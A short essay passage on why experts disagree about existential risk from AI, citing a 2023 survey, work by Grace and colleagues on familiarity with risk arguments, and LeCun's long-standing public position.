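Each camp also suspects the other of not understanding the subject. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, many machine-learning experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety. On the other side, 55% of respondents to a 2023 survey question thought people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

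Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the disagreement. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. But people who are already worried have more reason to think about it, so this doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people more worried. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain LeCun's position, since he has debated these arguments in public for years.
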